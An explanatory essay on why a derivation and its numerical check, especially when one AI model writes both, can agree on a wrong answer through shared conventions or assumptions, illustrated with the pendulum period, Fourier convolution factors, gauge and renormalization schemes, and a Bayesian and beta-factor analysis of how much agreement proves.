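# Shared conventions and assumptions as common errors in AI physics derivations and their numerical checks

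## Checking a formula by computing the same quantity numerically

In theoretical physics, a derivation uses analytic steps, mostly algebra and calculus, to get from the equations for a system to a formula for some quantity. A numerical check is a program that computes the same quantity in a different way, such as by simulating the system, evaluating an integral numerically or replacing continuous space and time with a grid, so that a physicist can compare its output with the formula. AI systems now do both, often in one session. A wrong factor of 2π, or a simplification that does not hold for the case at hand, can then enter both the derivation and the program, so that the two results match even though both are wrong.

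Such comparisons are routine. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, describe the usual workflow, in which researchers model a system, derive predictions analytically and run simulations to test how it behaves. On the narrow definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, a simulation is a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. Someone has to write down the equation before the computer can move the system forward (American Scientist, *The Nature of Scientific Proof in the Age of Simulations*), so everything the program then does depends on that equation.

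The comparison is useful because the two methods are prone to different errors. Analytic work can go wrong through lost minus signs, dropped factors and bad changes of variable. A simulation doesn't involve those steps, but it can go wrong through rounding or time steps that are too coarse. A lost minus sign and a coarse time step are unlikely to shift both results by the same amount, so a mistake in either method normally shows up as disagreement.

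Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, used this kind of check on about 600 candidate expressions. They had Google's Gemini Deep Think model look for an exact expression for an integral, I(N, α), that governs the gravitational radiation from cosmic strings (hypothetical thread-like defects left over from the early universe). The system generated a Python function to evaluate each candidate and compared the results with high-precision numerical integration at random parameter values. This eliminated more than 80% of the search branches, some for algebraic errors and others because the expression was numerically unstable. But the comparison tested only the integral. The radiated power is I(N, α) multiplied by 32Gμ²/(π³N²), and a wrong power of π in that prefactor would not have affected any of the comparisons.

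Numerical checks have two other limits, even when they share no conventions or assumptions with the derivation. First, a numerical case can disprove a general claim but cannot prove one, and the benchmark *PHYRD* (2026) includes this rule in its procedure for verifying physics results. Second, the check tests only the final formula, not the steps leading to it. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, describes an agent whose symbolic derivation gave a negative intermediate coefficient while its manuscript presented a positive final one. Numerical derivatives confirmed the final expression, and the agent treated the whole derivation as established, although it was missing the step that would explain the sign change.

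### The period of a pendulum

A simple pendulum is a weight on a massless rigid rod of length L, swinging under gravity g without friction. If θ is its angle from the vertical, the equation of motion is

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

Textbooks then replace sin θ with θ, which is very nearly right for small angles measured in radians. The equation becomes linear, its solution for a pendulum released at rest from θ₀ is θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t), and the motion repeats after a time

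T₀ = 2π√(L/g).

For a pendulum one metre long, with g = 9.81 m/s², this comes to 2.006 seconds.

To check the formula, a short program starts the pendulum at rest at θ₀, computes the acceleration −(g/L)θ, updates the speed and the angle, moves on by a small time step and repeats until the weight has come back. It prints 2.006 seconds. Comparing this with the formula's result would expose a mistake in the algebra. Leaving out the 2 would give π√(L/g), or 1.003 seconds, and swapping g and L under the root would give almost 20 seconds.

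The program still gives 2.006 seconds when the same pendulum is released from 90 degrees. Its equation is linear, so multiplying a solution by any constant gives another solution with the same timing, and the period cannot depend on the amplitude. A finer time step does not help. With a standard leapfrog integrator (one that updates speed and position alternately) and a step of 0.01 seconds, the program and the formula agree to about 0.004%. Cutting the step to 0.001 seconds makes the gap a hundred times smaller, which only brings the program closer to the wrong period.

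For the right number one keeps sin θ. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, get the period from conservation of energy: the height lost at each angle fixes the speed there, and integrating the time over a quarter of the cycle and multiplying by four gives

T = 4√(L/g) K(k), with k = sin(θ₀/2),

where K(k) is the integral of 1/√(1 − k² sin²φ) from φ = 0 to π/2, the complete elliptic integral of the first kind. When k is close to zero, K is close to π/2 and the textbook formula comes back. At 90 degrees K is 1.854, and T is 1.18 times T₀.

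| Release angle | Formula T₀ (s) | Program, linearized equation (s) | Exact period (s) | Exact period ÷ T₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7° | 2.006 | 2.006 | 2.008 | 1.001 |
| 30° | 2.006 | 2.006 | 2.041 | 1.017 |
| 60° | 2.006 | 2.006 | 2.153 | 1.073 |
| 90° | 2.006 | 2.006 | 2.368 | 1.180 |

The second and third columns agree in every row, but in the last row the true period is 18% longer than both values. (Lima and Arun put the error at 15.3% because they divide the same gap by the exact period instead of by T₀.) At 7 degrees the approximation is acceptable, since its error is only about 0.1%, the typical experimental error with a stopwatch.

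The program has no bug in the ordinary sense. Computational scientists distinguish code verification (whether the program solves its equations correctly), solution verification (whether a particular run's numerical resolution is fine enough) and validation (whether the equations represent physical reality). *Integrating Slides, Mathematics, and Simulation in One Page* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses this division for AI-generated teaching simulations. At 90 degrees, the linearized pendulum program passes both kinds of verification but fails validation, which a comparison with T₀ does not test.

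### Conventions and assumptions

An assumption is a claim about the physical system that can be false. Replacing sin θ with θ is an assumption, and so are boundary conditions and the neglect of air resistance. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026) splits computational physics into a numerical core, which integrates the chosen equations, and a physical core, which selects the equations and boundary conditions. Assumptions belong to the physical core. If a derivation and the code that checks it start from the same physical core, their agreement is evidence only about the mathematics and the numerics.

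A convention is a choice of definition that does not change the physics as long as everyone uses it consistently. The definition of a pendulum's period is one example. Lima and Arun timed their pendulum between two successive passages through the lowest point, which is half a full cycle, so they had to double the reading before comparing it with T. A physicist could instead define the period as a single swing and halve the formula. Using a number from one convention in the other causes an error, and the numerical check will not reveal it if the formula and the program both contain the same error.

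### Where the term "common mode" comes from

Engineers ran into this problem with backup parts. A safety system carries duplicates so that one can fail without harm, and calculations of its reliability often assume that the duplicates fail independently. If two pumps each fail to start once in a thousand demands, and the failures are independent, both should fail together once in a million demands. But if both pumps run from one power supply that fails once in ten thousand demands, the supply alone will stop them both a hundred times as often as that.

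A shared design has the same effect. *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* (Wyman and Johnson, 1997) describes a failure of the trip breakers, the switches that shut down a reactor, at the Salem nuclear plant. A spring was supposed to open each breaker when the voltage dropped, but nobody had lubricated the pivots, and in time the spring could no longer overcome the friction. Every breaker had the same mechanism, so none of them would have tripped on low voltage, and adding another of the same design would not have helped.

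The terms "common mode failure" and "common cause failure" come from reactor safety. *The Common Mode Failure Study Discipline* (Jacobs, 1970) described a common mode failure study for the protection system of a General Electric boiling water reactor. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, dates the first guideline on modelling these failures to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, gives the standard definition in its entry *common mode failure* (2014) as the failure of two or more parts in the same manner from a single event or cause. Its entry *common cause failures* (2015) adds that the items would otherwise be considered independent.

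Parts need not be identical to fail from a shared cause. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item C-13*, the concern began with identical components in near-identical conditions and later widened to cases such as one set of sensors feeding both the control system and the protection system of a reactor. The shared-sensor case is the closest parallel to a derivation and its check, because a faulty sensor corrupts both systems even though they do different jobs with different equipment.

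A common-mode error, then, is an error that enters two calculations from the same source and changes both results in the same way. The small-angle assumption at 90 degrees is an example. Such an error is harder to notice than a stuck breaker, which becomes obvious when the reactor fails to shut down, because the two results still match, as the physicist hoped they would.

In principle, the remedy is to compare the result with an outside reference, meaning a fact, value or program that somebody fixed without using the choice being tested. For the pendulum, this can be a measurement. Lima and Arun hung a lead weight on 1.5 metres of sewing thread and timed it with a laser and a light sensor, at amplitudes up to 90 degrees. For that length, T₀ is 2.46 seconds and the exact period at 90 degrees is 2.90 seconds, and their measurements follow the exact curve. Whether a reference is outside depends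 on which choice is being tested. The elliptic integral can test the small-angle assumption, but it can't test the neglect of air resistance because it leaves that out too, just as T₀ does. Lima and Arun attribute to air damping the measured periods that are systematically too long above 35 degrees.

An established program can also provide the numerical check. In *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a physicist supervised an AI coding agent that was rebuilding a calculation of how galaxies cluster. The agent resolved ten problems without help, including convention errors, by repeatedly running its code against tests based on CLASS-PT, an existing program for the same calculation. If the agent had written the tests from its own formulas, they would have missed any convention error that the code and the tests shared.

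### One language model on both sides

A large language model is a program that generates text, including equations and code, after training on a very large body of writing. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions, that are set during training and determine how it responds to input. Its context is the text available to it at a given moment, such as the problem statement, the conversation so far and the files it has opened.

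When one model derives a formula and then writes the check code in the same conversation, both results depend on the same weights, context and specification (the written statement of what to compute). Suppose a user wants the period of a pendulum and a numerical test of the answer. Lima and Arun complain that almost all introductory textbooks treat only small oscillations, and Lu and colleagues warn that models may fall back on standard textbook approximations without examining whether they hold. That tendency is in the weights, so it is present in both tasks. Once the derivation is finished, the linearized equation is also in the context, where the model can reuse it in the program. The correct check code differs from the useless version by a single function call, with −(g/L)·sin(θ) in place of −(g/L)·θ.

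The specification may also be incomplete. For example, "the period of a pendulum" leaves out how far the pendulum swings. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026) examines AI agents that set up physics simulations from descriptions in ordinary language. It finds that such descriptions are inherently underspecified, and that different ways of filling the gaps give simulations that are all physically valid but scientifically distinct. When the software's default settings fill a gap, the choice does not appear in the agent's list of assumptions, so a reader of that list can't question it.

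A current model would very probably get the pendulum right, since plenty of books also discuss large swings. The literature gives less guidance on research problems. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz had Claude Opus 4.5 do a particle-physics calculation and run its simulations. He saw excellent agreement early on, but later discovered that the paper's central formula came unchanged from a different physical system.

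Human authors have the same difficulty in a milder form. Dao and colleagues recomputed their results in Python but conceded that a second program by the same developer cannot exclude a shared error, so they had a colleague who had not worked on the development run a further computation in MATLAB. Other researchers keep the check but conclude less from it. *Finite-time divergence of kinetic-energy fluctuations in a Schrödinger-induction flow* (2026) used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex for exploratory derivations, code and consistency checks. Numerical and analytical results agreed to within 10⁻¹³ in all nine test cases. The author takes this as support for the implementation of the mathematical operators and rests the main results on the proofs.

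A numerical check has some value even when the same model wrote both the formula and the check, because an algebra error made after the shared choice of convention or assumption will usually produce a mismatch. The reader also needs to know what else agreement proves, and how to produce the check so that it would reveal an error in the shared choice too.

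## When a shared convention is harmless and when it is an error

A convention is a choice of definition, so it can't be false, but people can wrongly assume that a formula, program or number follows the same convention as the rest of a calculation. If a calculation uses only its own definitions, its factors of 2π can go anywhere. Mistakes become possible when it also uses something whose convention is already fixed, such as a formula recalled from a textbook, a library function, a measured constant, or the definition in the question.

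Recalled formulas cause errors in optics, for example. Light shining on an excited atom makes it emit more light, at a rate equal to the Einstein coefficient B times the energy density of the light. Physicists state that density either per unit of angular frequency or per unit of ordinary frequency (hertz). Hilborn (1982), in *Einstein coefficients, cross sections, f values, dipole moments, and all that*, shows that moving from angular to ordinary frequency makes the density 2π times larger and B 2π times smaller, so the rate does not change. But multiplying a B from a book that uses angular frequency by a density per hertz gives a rate 2π times too high, even though both numbers are correct in their own sources. Hilborn compared three textbooks and found three different relations between B and the coefficient for spontaneous emission, partly because the books used "intensity" for three different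 quantities.

Library functions have their own conventions. Particle physicists often integrate over unobserved momenta. *An adaptive inverse-problem framework for one-loop five-gluon BCJ numerators* (2026) divides such integrals by (2π)^D, where D is the number of spacetime dimensions, and notes that the programs that reduce them may divide by iπ^(D/2) instead. In four dimensions, forgetting to convert would make the result about 158 times too large and introduce a spurious factor of i, so the paper stores the conversion factor with the integrals. Even a single package can be inconsistent from the user's perspective. In *UFO Sightings with Matchete* (2026), two software formats define the same antisymmetric tensor with opposite signs, and one of the package's functions converts the sign while another does not.

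The unit of a measured constant may not reveal the convention. A turntable that rotates at one radian per second makes 0.16 cycles per second. Mohr and Phillips (2014), in *Dimensionless Units in the SI*, object that the official rules let people write both as plain inverse seconds. A physicist who reads "1 per second" as one hertz, when it meant one radian per second, will calculate a centrifugal force 39 times too large, because the force is proportional to the square of the angular frequency.

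### The convolution theorem

A convolution blurs one function with another:

(f∗g)(x) = ∫ f(x−y) g(y) dy.

A spectrometer with limited resolution, for instance, records the true shape of a spectral line convolved with the instrument's own response. Physicists often compute this with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a function of x as a sum of waves with different wavenumbers k. In the symmetric convention the transform is

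f̂(k) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ f(x) e^(−ikx) dx,

and the inverse has the same factor in front. In the unnormalized convention the forward transform has no factor, and the inverse carries 1/(2π).

The convolution theorem replaces the blurring integral with a product of two transforms. The proof in the University of Toronto's *Properties of Fourier transform* allows for any factor in front, which makes it easy to see where the √(2π) comes from. The transform of f∗g is a double integral over x and y with one factor of 1/√(2π) in front. Substituting x = y + z splits it into an integral over f times an integral over g. But f̂ and ĝ each have a factor of 1/√(2π), so their product contains two such factors instead of one. Restoring the balance gives

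- symmetric convention: transform of f∗g = √(2π) f̂ ĝ
- unnormalized convention: transform of f∗g = f̂ ĝ.

Suppose the line has the shape f(x) = e^(−x²/2) and the instrument's response is g(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π). The area under the response is one, so blurring spreads the light out without changing the total. Direct integration gives a blurred line of e^(−x²/4)/√2, which peaks at 0.707. The symmetric convention gives the same answer. In that convention, f̂ is e^(−k²/2) and ĝ is e^(−k²/2)/√(2π). Their product times √(2π) is e^(−k²), and the inverse transform of that peaks at 0.707.

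Suppose someone remembers only that the transform of a convolution is the product of the transforms, and applies this in the symmetric convention. The peak comes out at 0.282, which is the right value multiplied by 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. The blurred line still has the right shape and width, so a plot scaled to its own maximum would look correct.

The remembered identity holds for the unnormalized transform. It can also hold for the symmetric one, because some authors, such as Walter Rudin, include a scaling factor in the definition of convolution, which can absorb the √(2π) (Cook 2022, *Reverse engineering Fourier conventions*). For the ordinary definition, Cook uses the factor in the theorem as a clue to which of eight Fourier conventions a book follows.

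Whether the check code exposes the mistake depends on how it computes the blurred line. A program that adds up f(x−y)g(y) over a fine grid of y values never uses the theorem, and it prints 0.707. A program that evaluates both symmetric transforms numerically, multiplies them and transforms back relies on the same remembered identity as the derivation, so it prints 0.282. (Library Fourier routines have normalizations of their own, which simulation code also has to track.)

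### Four ways for a derivation and its check to compare

The first three rows of the table use the peak height of the blurred line. In the last row, the requested quantity is the blurred line's transform at k = 0 in the unnormalized convention, but the derivation and the code both use the symmetric convention.

| Case | Derivation | Check code | Right answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both use one convention consistently | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | They agree, and the physical result is right |
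| 2. One side mixes conventions | 0.282 | 0.707 | 0.707 | They disagree, so the check works |
| 3. Both mix conventions in the same way | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.707 | They agree on a wrong result |
| 4. Both are consistent, but the question uses another convention | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.507 | They agree on the answer to a different question |

Disagreement between a derivation and its numerical check can also expose an assumption that only one of them makes. In *Bethe Ansatz with a Large Language Model* (2026), a language model derived equations for quantum systems using the Bethe ansatz, a trial form for their exact states. It made convention errors, such as an extra minus sign or momenta in the wrong order. It also sometimes assumed that the simplest version of the ansatz would work without checking all the conditions. The numerical data did not depend on that assumption, so the model's equations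 failed to match them, and the model corrected the mistake by switching to the more complicated version the problem needed.

The comparison looks the same in case 3 as in case 1, so a physicist needs another fact to tell them apart. The total amount of light would be enough here. The instrument's response has an area of one, so blurring should preserve the total, but the blurred line has lost 60% of its light.

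Case 4 differs in that the derivation and the code are both correct as calculations, so a reader could find the error only by checking them against the question. At k = 0 the unnormalized transform is the area under the line, 2.507, and the symmetric transform is that area divided by √(2π). *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model Kimi-K3 derived the requested charge correctly and then rescaled it to a more familiar normalization.

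Sometimes the question is at fault because it leaves a convention unspecified. Liu and colleagues found such gaps in some draft problems by trying them on a model and reading its responses. They then added details such as the orientation of a contour or the normalization of an oscillator. If a question leaves the convention open, choosing one and stating it is not an error.

A derivation and its numerical check can also disagree when both are right. If the derivation uses the symmetric transform and the code uses the unnormalized one, they will give 1.000 and 2.507 for the same transform at k = 0. Because equivalent answers may differ in convention, Liu and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers that a program could not match symbolically to the reference. For GPT-6.1-Sol, the symbolic comparison alone accepted 68% of the answers and the full procedure accepted 100%, though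 differences in algebraic form probably explain much of that gap.

### What changes when the convention changes

An observable is a quantity that an experiment can measure, such as the height of the blurred line or the rate at which an atom emits light. Its value doesn't change when a physicist switches convention throughout the calculation, unlike the values of convention-dependent quantities such as f̂(0) or the Einstein coefficient B. In *Quantum circuit representation and incomplete Bell measurements in Compton scattering* (2026), for example, choosing different phases for the incoming and outgoing particle states changes the phases of the amplitudes (the complex numbers whose squared sizes give probabilities) but not the probabilities. Two programs can therefore give different amplitudes and still predict the same experimental results.

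Making a replacement everywhere in a calculation also separates conventions from assumptions. Replacing the symmetric transform with the unnormalized one everywhere, including in the convolution theorem, leaves the peak at 0.707. Replacing sin θ with θ everywhere in the pendulum calculation changes the predicted period at 90 degrees, and timing the pendulum with a stopwatch can show which value is right.

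Changing the convention can also reveal that two conventions have been mixed. If someone changes the definition of the transform but keeps the factor-free theorem they remember, the peak jumps from 0.282 to 0.707. This is why physicists sometimes change conventions on purpose as a test.

The choice of gauge works like a choice of notation, though it looks less like one. Physicists often describe a magnetic field by a vector potential A, whose curl is the field, and many potentials give the same field. For a uniform field of strength B along the z axis, two common choices are A = (−By, 0, 0) and A = (−By/2, Bx/2, 0). With either one, a particle of charge q and mass m circles at the angular frequency qB/m. But a derivation that takes the x component from the first potential and the y component from the second describes a field of 1.5B, so the frequency comes out 50% too high. A program that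 starts from the same mixed potential will give the same wrong frequency.

### When an observable seems to depend on the scheme

Renormalization is harder to classify. Many calculations in quantum field theory produce infinite terms, which physicists remove with a subtraction procedure called a renormalization scheme. They also have to choose an energy scale, and the masses and couplings in the equations then depend on the scheme and often on the scale.

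The b quark, for instance, has a mass of 4.18 GeV in the widely used MS-bar scheme and 4.65 GeV in the 1S scheme, according to *Quark Masses* (Barnett, Lellouch and Manohar, 2023). But the ratio of two quark masses does not depend on the scheme, apart from small electromagnetic corrections, as long as both masses use the same one.

So far a scheme is a convention like any other, and people can mix schemes as they mix Fourier transform conventions. For example, putting a mass of 4.65 GeV from another scheme into an MS-bar formula proportional to the square of the mass would raise the result by 24%. A numerical check can also raise a false alarm. Huston, Rabbertz and Zanderighi (2023), in *Quantum Chromodynamics*, note that the equation for how the strong coupling changes with energy depends on the scheme from the third coefficient onwards, so a program that computes that coefficient in another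 scheme will disagree with a correct derivation.

However, predictions for observables can also depend on the scheme. Physicists usually write a prediction as a power series in the coupling and can compute only the first few terms. Dams and Kleiss say in *Renormalization-Scheme-Independent Perturbation Theory by Resumming Logarithms* that the full series should not depend on these unphysical choices, but the truncated series does. The energy scale appears both explicitly in the terms of the series and inside the coupling. The two effects cancel in the full series, but truncation removes some of the terms required for them to cancel.

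The pendulum has a similar problem, with the advantage that the exact answer is known. One can expand the period in powers of the release angle θ₀, in radians, or in powers of k = sin(θ₀/2), which appears in the exact formula:

T/T₀ = 1 + θ₀²/16 + …

T/T₀ = 1 + k²/4 + …

At 90 degrees, both complete series give 1.180. With only the terms shown, the first gives 1.154 and the second gives 1.125. With one more term each, they give 1.176 and 1.160.

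The choice between θ₀ and k is a convention, but stopping the series relies on the assumption that the remaining terms are too small to matter for this pendulum. The period seems to depend on the convention only because that assumption is not quite true. Similarly, in renormalization the scheme is a convention and the truncation is an assumption, and the choice of scheme affects the size of the truncation error.

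*Charge cross-over at the U(1)-Higgs phase transition* traces spurious scheme dependence to truncation and derives error bars from that dependence. Error bars derived this way can be too small. The two pendulum estimates, 1.154 and 1.125, differ by only 0.029, but both are too low, the second by 0.055.

Truncation errors also matter when converting between schemes. The pole mass is another definition of a quark's mass. For the b quark, it equals the MS-bar mass times 1 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.03, with each correction coming from the next order of the calculation. Barnett and colleagues report that including the third-order term lowers the resulting MS-bar mass by about 135 MeV, more than four times the 30 MeV uncertainty on the 4.18 GeV figure.

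A derivation and its check code can agree to ten digits when they use the same scheme, scale and number of terms, even if the next term would shift both results by several percent. Two correct calculations in different schemes can differ by about the size of the first omitted term, so a physicist has to estimate that term before deciding whether a mismatch is a failure.

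## How much agreement proves when errors are shared

Most physicists trust a formula more once a program has reproduced its numbers. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Each of the two calculations is fairly reliable.
2. Their errors are independent, so a mistake in one does not make a mistake in the other more likely.
3. Independent errors rarely produce the same wrong number.
4. Therefore, if the two calculations agree, they are very probably right.

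The conclusion follows from the premises and is strong with ordinary figures. But shared conventions and assumptions make errors dependent, and even independent errors can produce the same wrong number, because both results may be off by the same factor, such as 2 or π.

### When the errors are independent

Suppose, for illustration, that the derivation and the check code are each wrong 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong result 5% of the time. Out of 10,000 problems, both are right in 6,400 and both are wrong in 400. In 20 of those 400, their wrong results match. That makes 6,420 agreements, of which 20, or 0.3%, are wrong.

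Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in a form that is easier to generalize. If the derivation is right, the check agrees when it is also right, which has probability 0.8. If the derivation is wrong, the check agrees only when it is also wrong and gives the same value, which has probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 80. Before the check, the odds that the derivation was right were 4 to 1. Agreement multiplies them by 80, to 320 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

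Neither side has to be very reliable for this to work. If each is wrong half the time, an agreed answer has only a 5% chance of being wrong. Even if each is wrong 80% of the time, an agreed answer is right more often than not. But the relevant error rate is the one for similar problems, and it may be far higher for research problems than for textbook exercises.

### When the errors have a common source

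Now suppose that half of each side's errors come from a common source, such as a misremembered theorem, and that this source always gives both sides the same wrong value. Each side is still wrong 20% of the time. Out of 10,000 problems, the common source makes both results wrong in 1,000. In the other 9,000, each side makes an error of its own one time in nine, or 1,000 times, for a total of 2,000 errors per side.

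| Out of 10,000 problems | All errors independent | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Agree and right | 6,400 | 7,111 |
| Agree and wrong | 20 | 1,006 |
| Disagree | 3,580 | 1,883 |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 0.3% | 12.4% |

The likelihood ratio falls from 80 to about 1.8. Agreement also rises from 64% of problems to 81%, so a team whose checks nearly always match can't take that as a sign that its checks are good.

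For the general formula, let p be each side's error rate, c the chance that two independent wrong results coincide, and β the fraction of each side's errors that come from the common source. The common source strikes with probability βp. When it doesn't, each side makes its own error with probability

q = (1 − β)p / (1 − βp),

which keeps the total error rate at p.

If the derivation is right, the common source did not strike, and the check agrees as long as it avoids an error of its own. The probability of that is 1 − q, which simplifies to (1 − p)/(1 − βp). If the derivation is wrong, the common source is responsible with probability β, and then agreement is certain. Otherwise the check has to make its own error and hit the same value, which adds (1 − β)qc. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

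likelihood ratio = (1 − p) / [β(1 − βp) + (1 − β)²pc].

With p = 0.2 and c = 0.05, the formula gives these values:

| Fraction of errors shared (β) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of error after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 40 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 14 | 1.8% |
| 10% | 7.5 | 3.2% |
| 20% | 4.0 | 5.8% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 12% |
| 100% | 1 | 20% |

Most of the drop in the likelihood ratio happens while β is small. The ratio is then close to (1 − p)/(β + pc), and pc is only 0.01 here, so raising β from zero to 1% halves it. When β is large, making coincidences impossible would hardly help, since the ratio is still only 1.8 with β at 50% and c at zero.

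The 12% figure holds only if a shared error always leaves the two sides in agreement. But one side may contain a further slip that makes the results differ. If such slips are as common on these problems as on the others, the chance of error after agreement is about 10%.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers use the same β for backup equipment. In their beta-factor model, a fraction β of a component's failures comes from causes that disable its duplicate as well, and the remaining failures are independent. If each of two pumps fails with probability Q, both fail with probability of about

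βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

In the earlier example of two pumps on one power supply, β is about a tenth, and the first term is more than a hundred times the second. Q is so small that engineers can ignore corrections such as the 1 − βp in the formula for agreement, but these corrections matter at an error rate of 20%.

The formula for agreement needs the extra quantity c because two wrong calculations mislead a physicist only if they are wrong in the same way, whereas two failed pumps are a disaster however they failed.

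The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) lists the beta-factor model among the special models for common cause events. These events exclude cases in which one component's failure causes another's, because engineers normally model those separately. A program that copies a wrong coefficient from the derivation is such a case. But the copied coefficient makes the program and the derivation match, just as a shared misconception would, so β has to cover both when it is used to judge agreement.

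Engineers estimate β from failure records or from checklists about design and maintenance. For a derivation and its check, the nearest equivalent is the measured correlation between the errors of different AI models. A single β also leaves out the difficulty of the problem. The derivation and the check are both more likely to fail on a hard problem, even if they share no particular mistake, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of independently written programs.

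### Independent errors that give the same number

The 5% chance of coincidence is reasonable if wrong results can fall almost anywhere. But convention errors usually multiply the answer by one of a few factors, such as 2, 1/2, π, 2π or −1. If both sides make independent errors of this kind, the chance that they pick the same factor is the sum of the squared frequencies. Suppose that four factors occur, with frequencies of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The chance of a match is then

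0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30.

With five possible factors, this chance can't be lower than 0.20, the value when all five are equally common.

If no errors are shared, setting c = 0.30 in the formula reduces the likelihood ratio from 80 to 13 and raises the chance of error after agreement to 1.8%. This assumes the worst case, that every error is a convention error. If only 40% are, and the rest never coincide, c is 0.4² × 0.30, or about 5%.

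The two mistakes can be unrelated and of different types, yet still give the same wrong answer. In the pendulum example, the derivation might lose the 2 in 2π√(L/g) and give 1.003 seconds for the one-metre pendulum. The program might solve the equation correctly but time only half a cycle, and it would also print 1.003 seconds.

Agreement to many digits does not rule out a shared error. It is good evidence against a bug that shifts the result by an arbitrary amount, because each further matching digit makes a coincidence about ten times less likely. It also helps to rule out a coarse grid or a small mistaken correction term. But one or two digits are enough to tell a factor of 2 from a factor of π, and if both sides have the same wrong factor, the remaining digits will match too. When the derivation and the program both misuse the convolution theorem for the blurred spectral line, they both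 give 0.2820947918, while the right answer is 0.7071067812. All ten digits match because both results are missing the same factor of √(2π), and they would also match if both results were right.

Disagreement is still informative when errors are shared. If the derivation and the numerical check report the same quantity in the same convention and differ by more than the numerical error, at least one of them is wrong. In the example with independent errors, a mismatch raises the chance that the derivation is wrong from 20% to 55%. With half the errors shared, the chance rises almost as much, to 53%, because a shared error cannot have caused the mismatch. The size of the mismatch may also help identify the cause, since a ratio of 6.283 suggests a misplaced 2π.

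The comparison catches fewer errors when the derivation and the check share some of them. The check disagrees with 99% of wrong derivations when errors are independent, but with only 50% when half the errors are shared.

### Many derivations and the models of group selection

β is an input to the formula, but a physicist has to decide whether a particular check is independent enough to count. Philosophers of science have studied this problem under the name "robustness", which means getting the same result in several different ways.

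Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, starts from the fact that a derivation becomes less reliable with every added step, if each step has the same small chance of error. At 1% per step, a 50-step derivation succeeds only 61% of the time. Adding separate derivations of the same result makes it less likely that all of them are wrong. If each of m derivations fails independently with probability p, all of them fail with probability p^m. For five derivations that each fail 20% of the time, that is 0.03%. But if half of each derivation's errors are common to all of them, they are all wrong at least 10% of the time, no matter how many more are added.

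Wimsatt calls the result of wrongly presuming independence "illusory robustness". His main example comes from evolutionary biology, where twelve mathematical models all seemed to show that natural selection between groups could rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then found strong effects of group selection in laboratory populations of flour beetles, and reexamined the models to see why they had not predicted these effects. Most of their simplifying assumptions differed, but five were widespread. Each model used at least three of the five, and five models used them all. All five were false, and each by itself made group selection look weaker.

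Different biologists built the models, and some of them were sympathetic to group selection, so having separate authors was not enough to make the errors independent. Wimsatt blames shared habits of simplification, such as treating a group as nothing more than a collection of individuals. He points out that such rules of thumb produce systematic errors instead of random ones, and two calculations can share a systematic error.

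### What follows from the shared part

In 1966, the population biologist Richard Levins defended the use of several simplified models with the slogan "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected on logical grounds. If all the models imply a result and one of them is known to be true, then the result is true. But if all the models are false, the result may still be false, and if nobody knows whether any of them is true, their agreement proves nothing. Orzack and Sober also argued that models that share a biological assumption can't be independent of one another.

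Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that a model is usually partly true and partly false. He wrote C for the core that all the models share and V₁, V₂ and so on for the parts that vary. If C together with each variation implies a result R, and the variations cover every admissible alternative, then C alone implies R. Agreement therefore shows that the result comes from the core rather than from a convenient simplification. It does not show whether the core is true, which Levins leaves to observation.

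In the pendulum example, C is the linearized equation, V₁ is the algebra that solves it on paper, and V₂ is the program that solves it in small time steps. The agreement between V₁ and V₂ shows that the period of 2.006 seconds follows from C, but C is wrong at an amplitude of 90 degrees.

Later defences of robustness are modest too. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, argues that a result common to several models is confirmed to some degree even without direct evidence. According to Lehtinen, any empirical support comes from strengthening indirect links and does not have to make the result highly probable. Few numerical checks come near the standard that *Derivational Robustness and Independence* sets for high confidence, which is to show that the result does not depend on any false assumption in the whole family of models.

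The same argument has arisen in climate science, where a survey of six leading journals found 118 articles since 1990 that cited agreement between models as a reason for confidence. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, examined arguments that such agreement makes a prediction about future climate likely to be true, significantly increases confidence in it, or makes the evidence for it more secure. She concluded that none of these arguments succeeded for the models of the time. Dethier attributes the problem to the use of agreement as evidence and expects other uses of the same models to be more informative. Similarly, changing an assumption in a check program and seeing how much the result changes reveals more about that assumption than another match would.

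### Repeating a check and varying it

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, found that two positive reports from one instrument can be stronger evidence than one from each of two instruments. In their model, an unreliable instrument gives random answers. Suppose each instrument has a 10% chance of being perfectly reliable, and otherwise reports "positive" at random 20% of the time. Two positive reports from the same instrument favour the hypothesis by a likelihood ratio of 3.8, compared with only 2.4 for one positive report from each of two such instruments. A random instrument seldom reports "positive" twice in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument is reliable.

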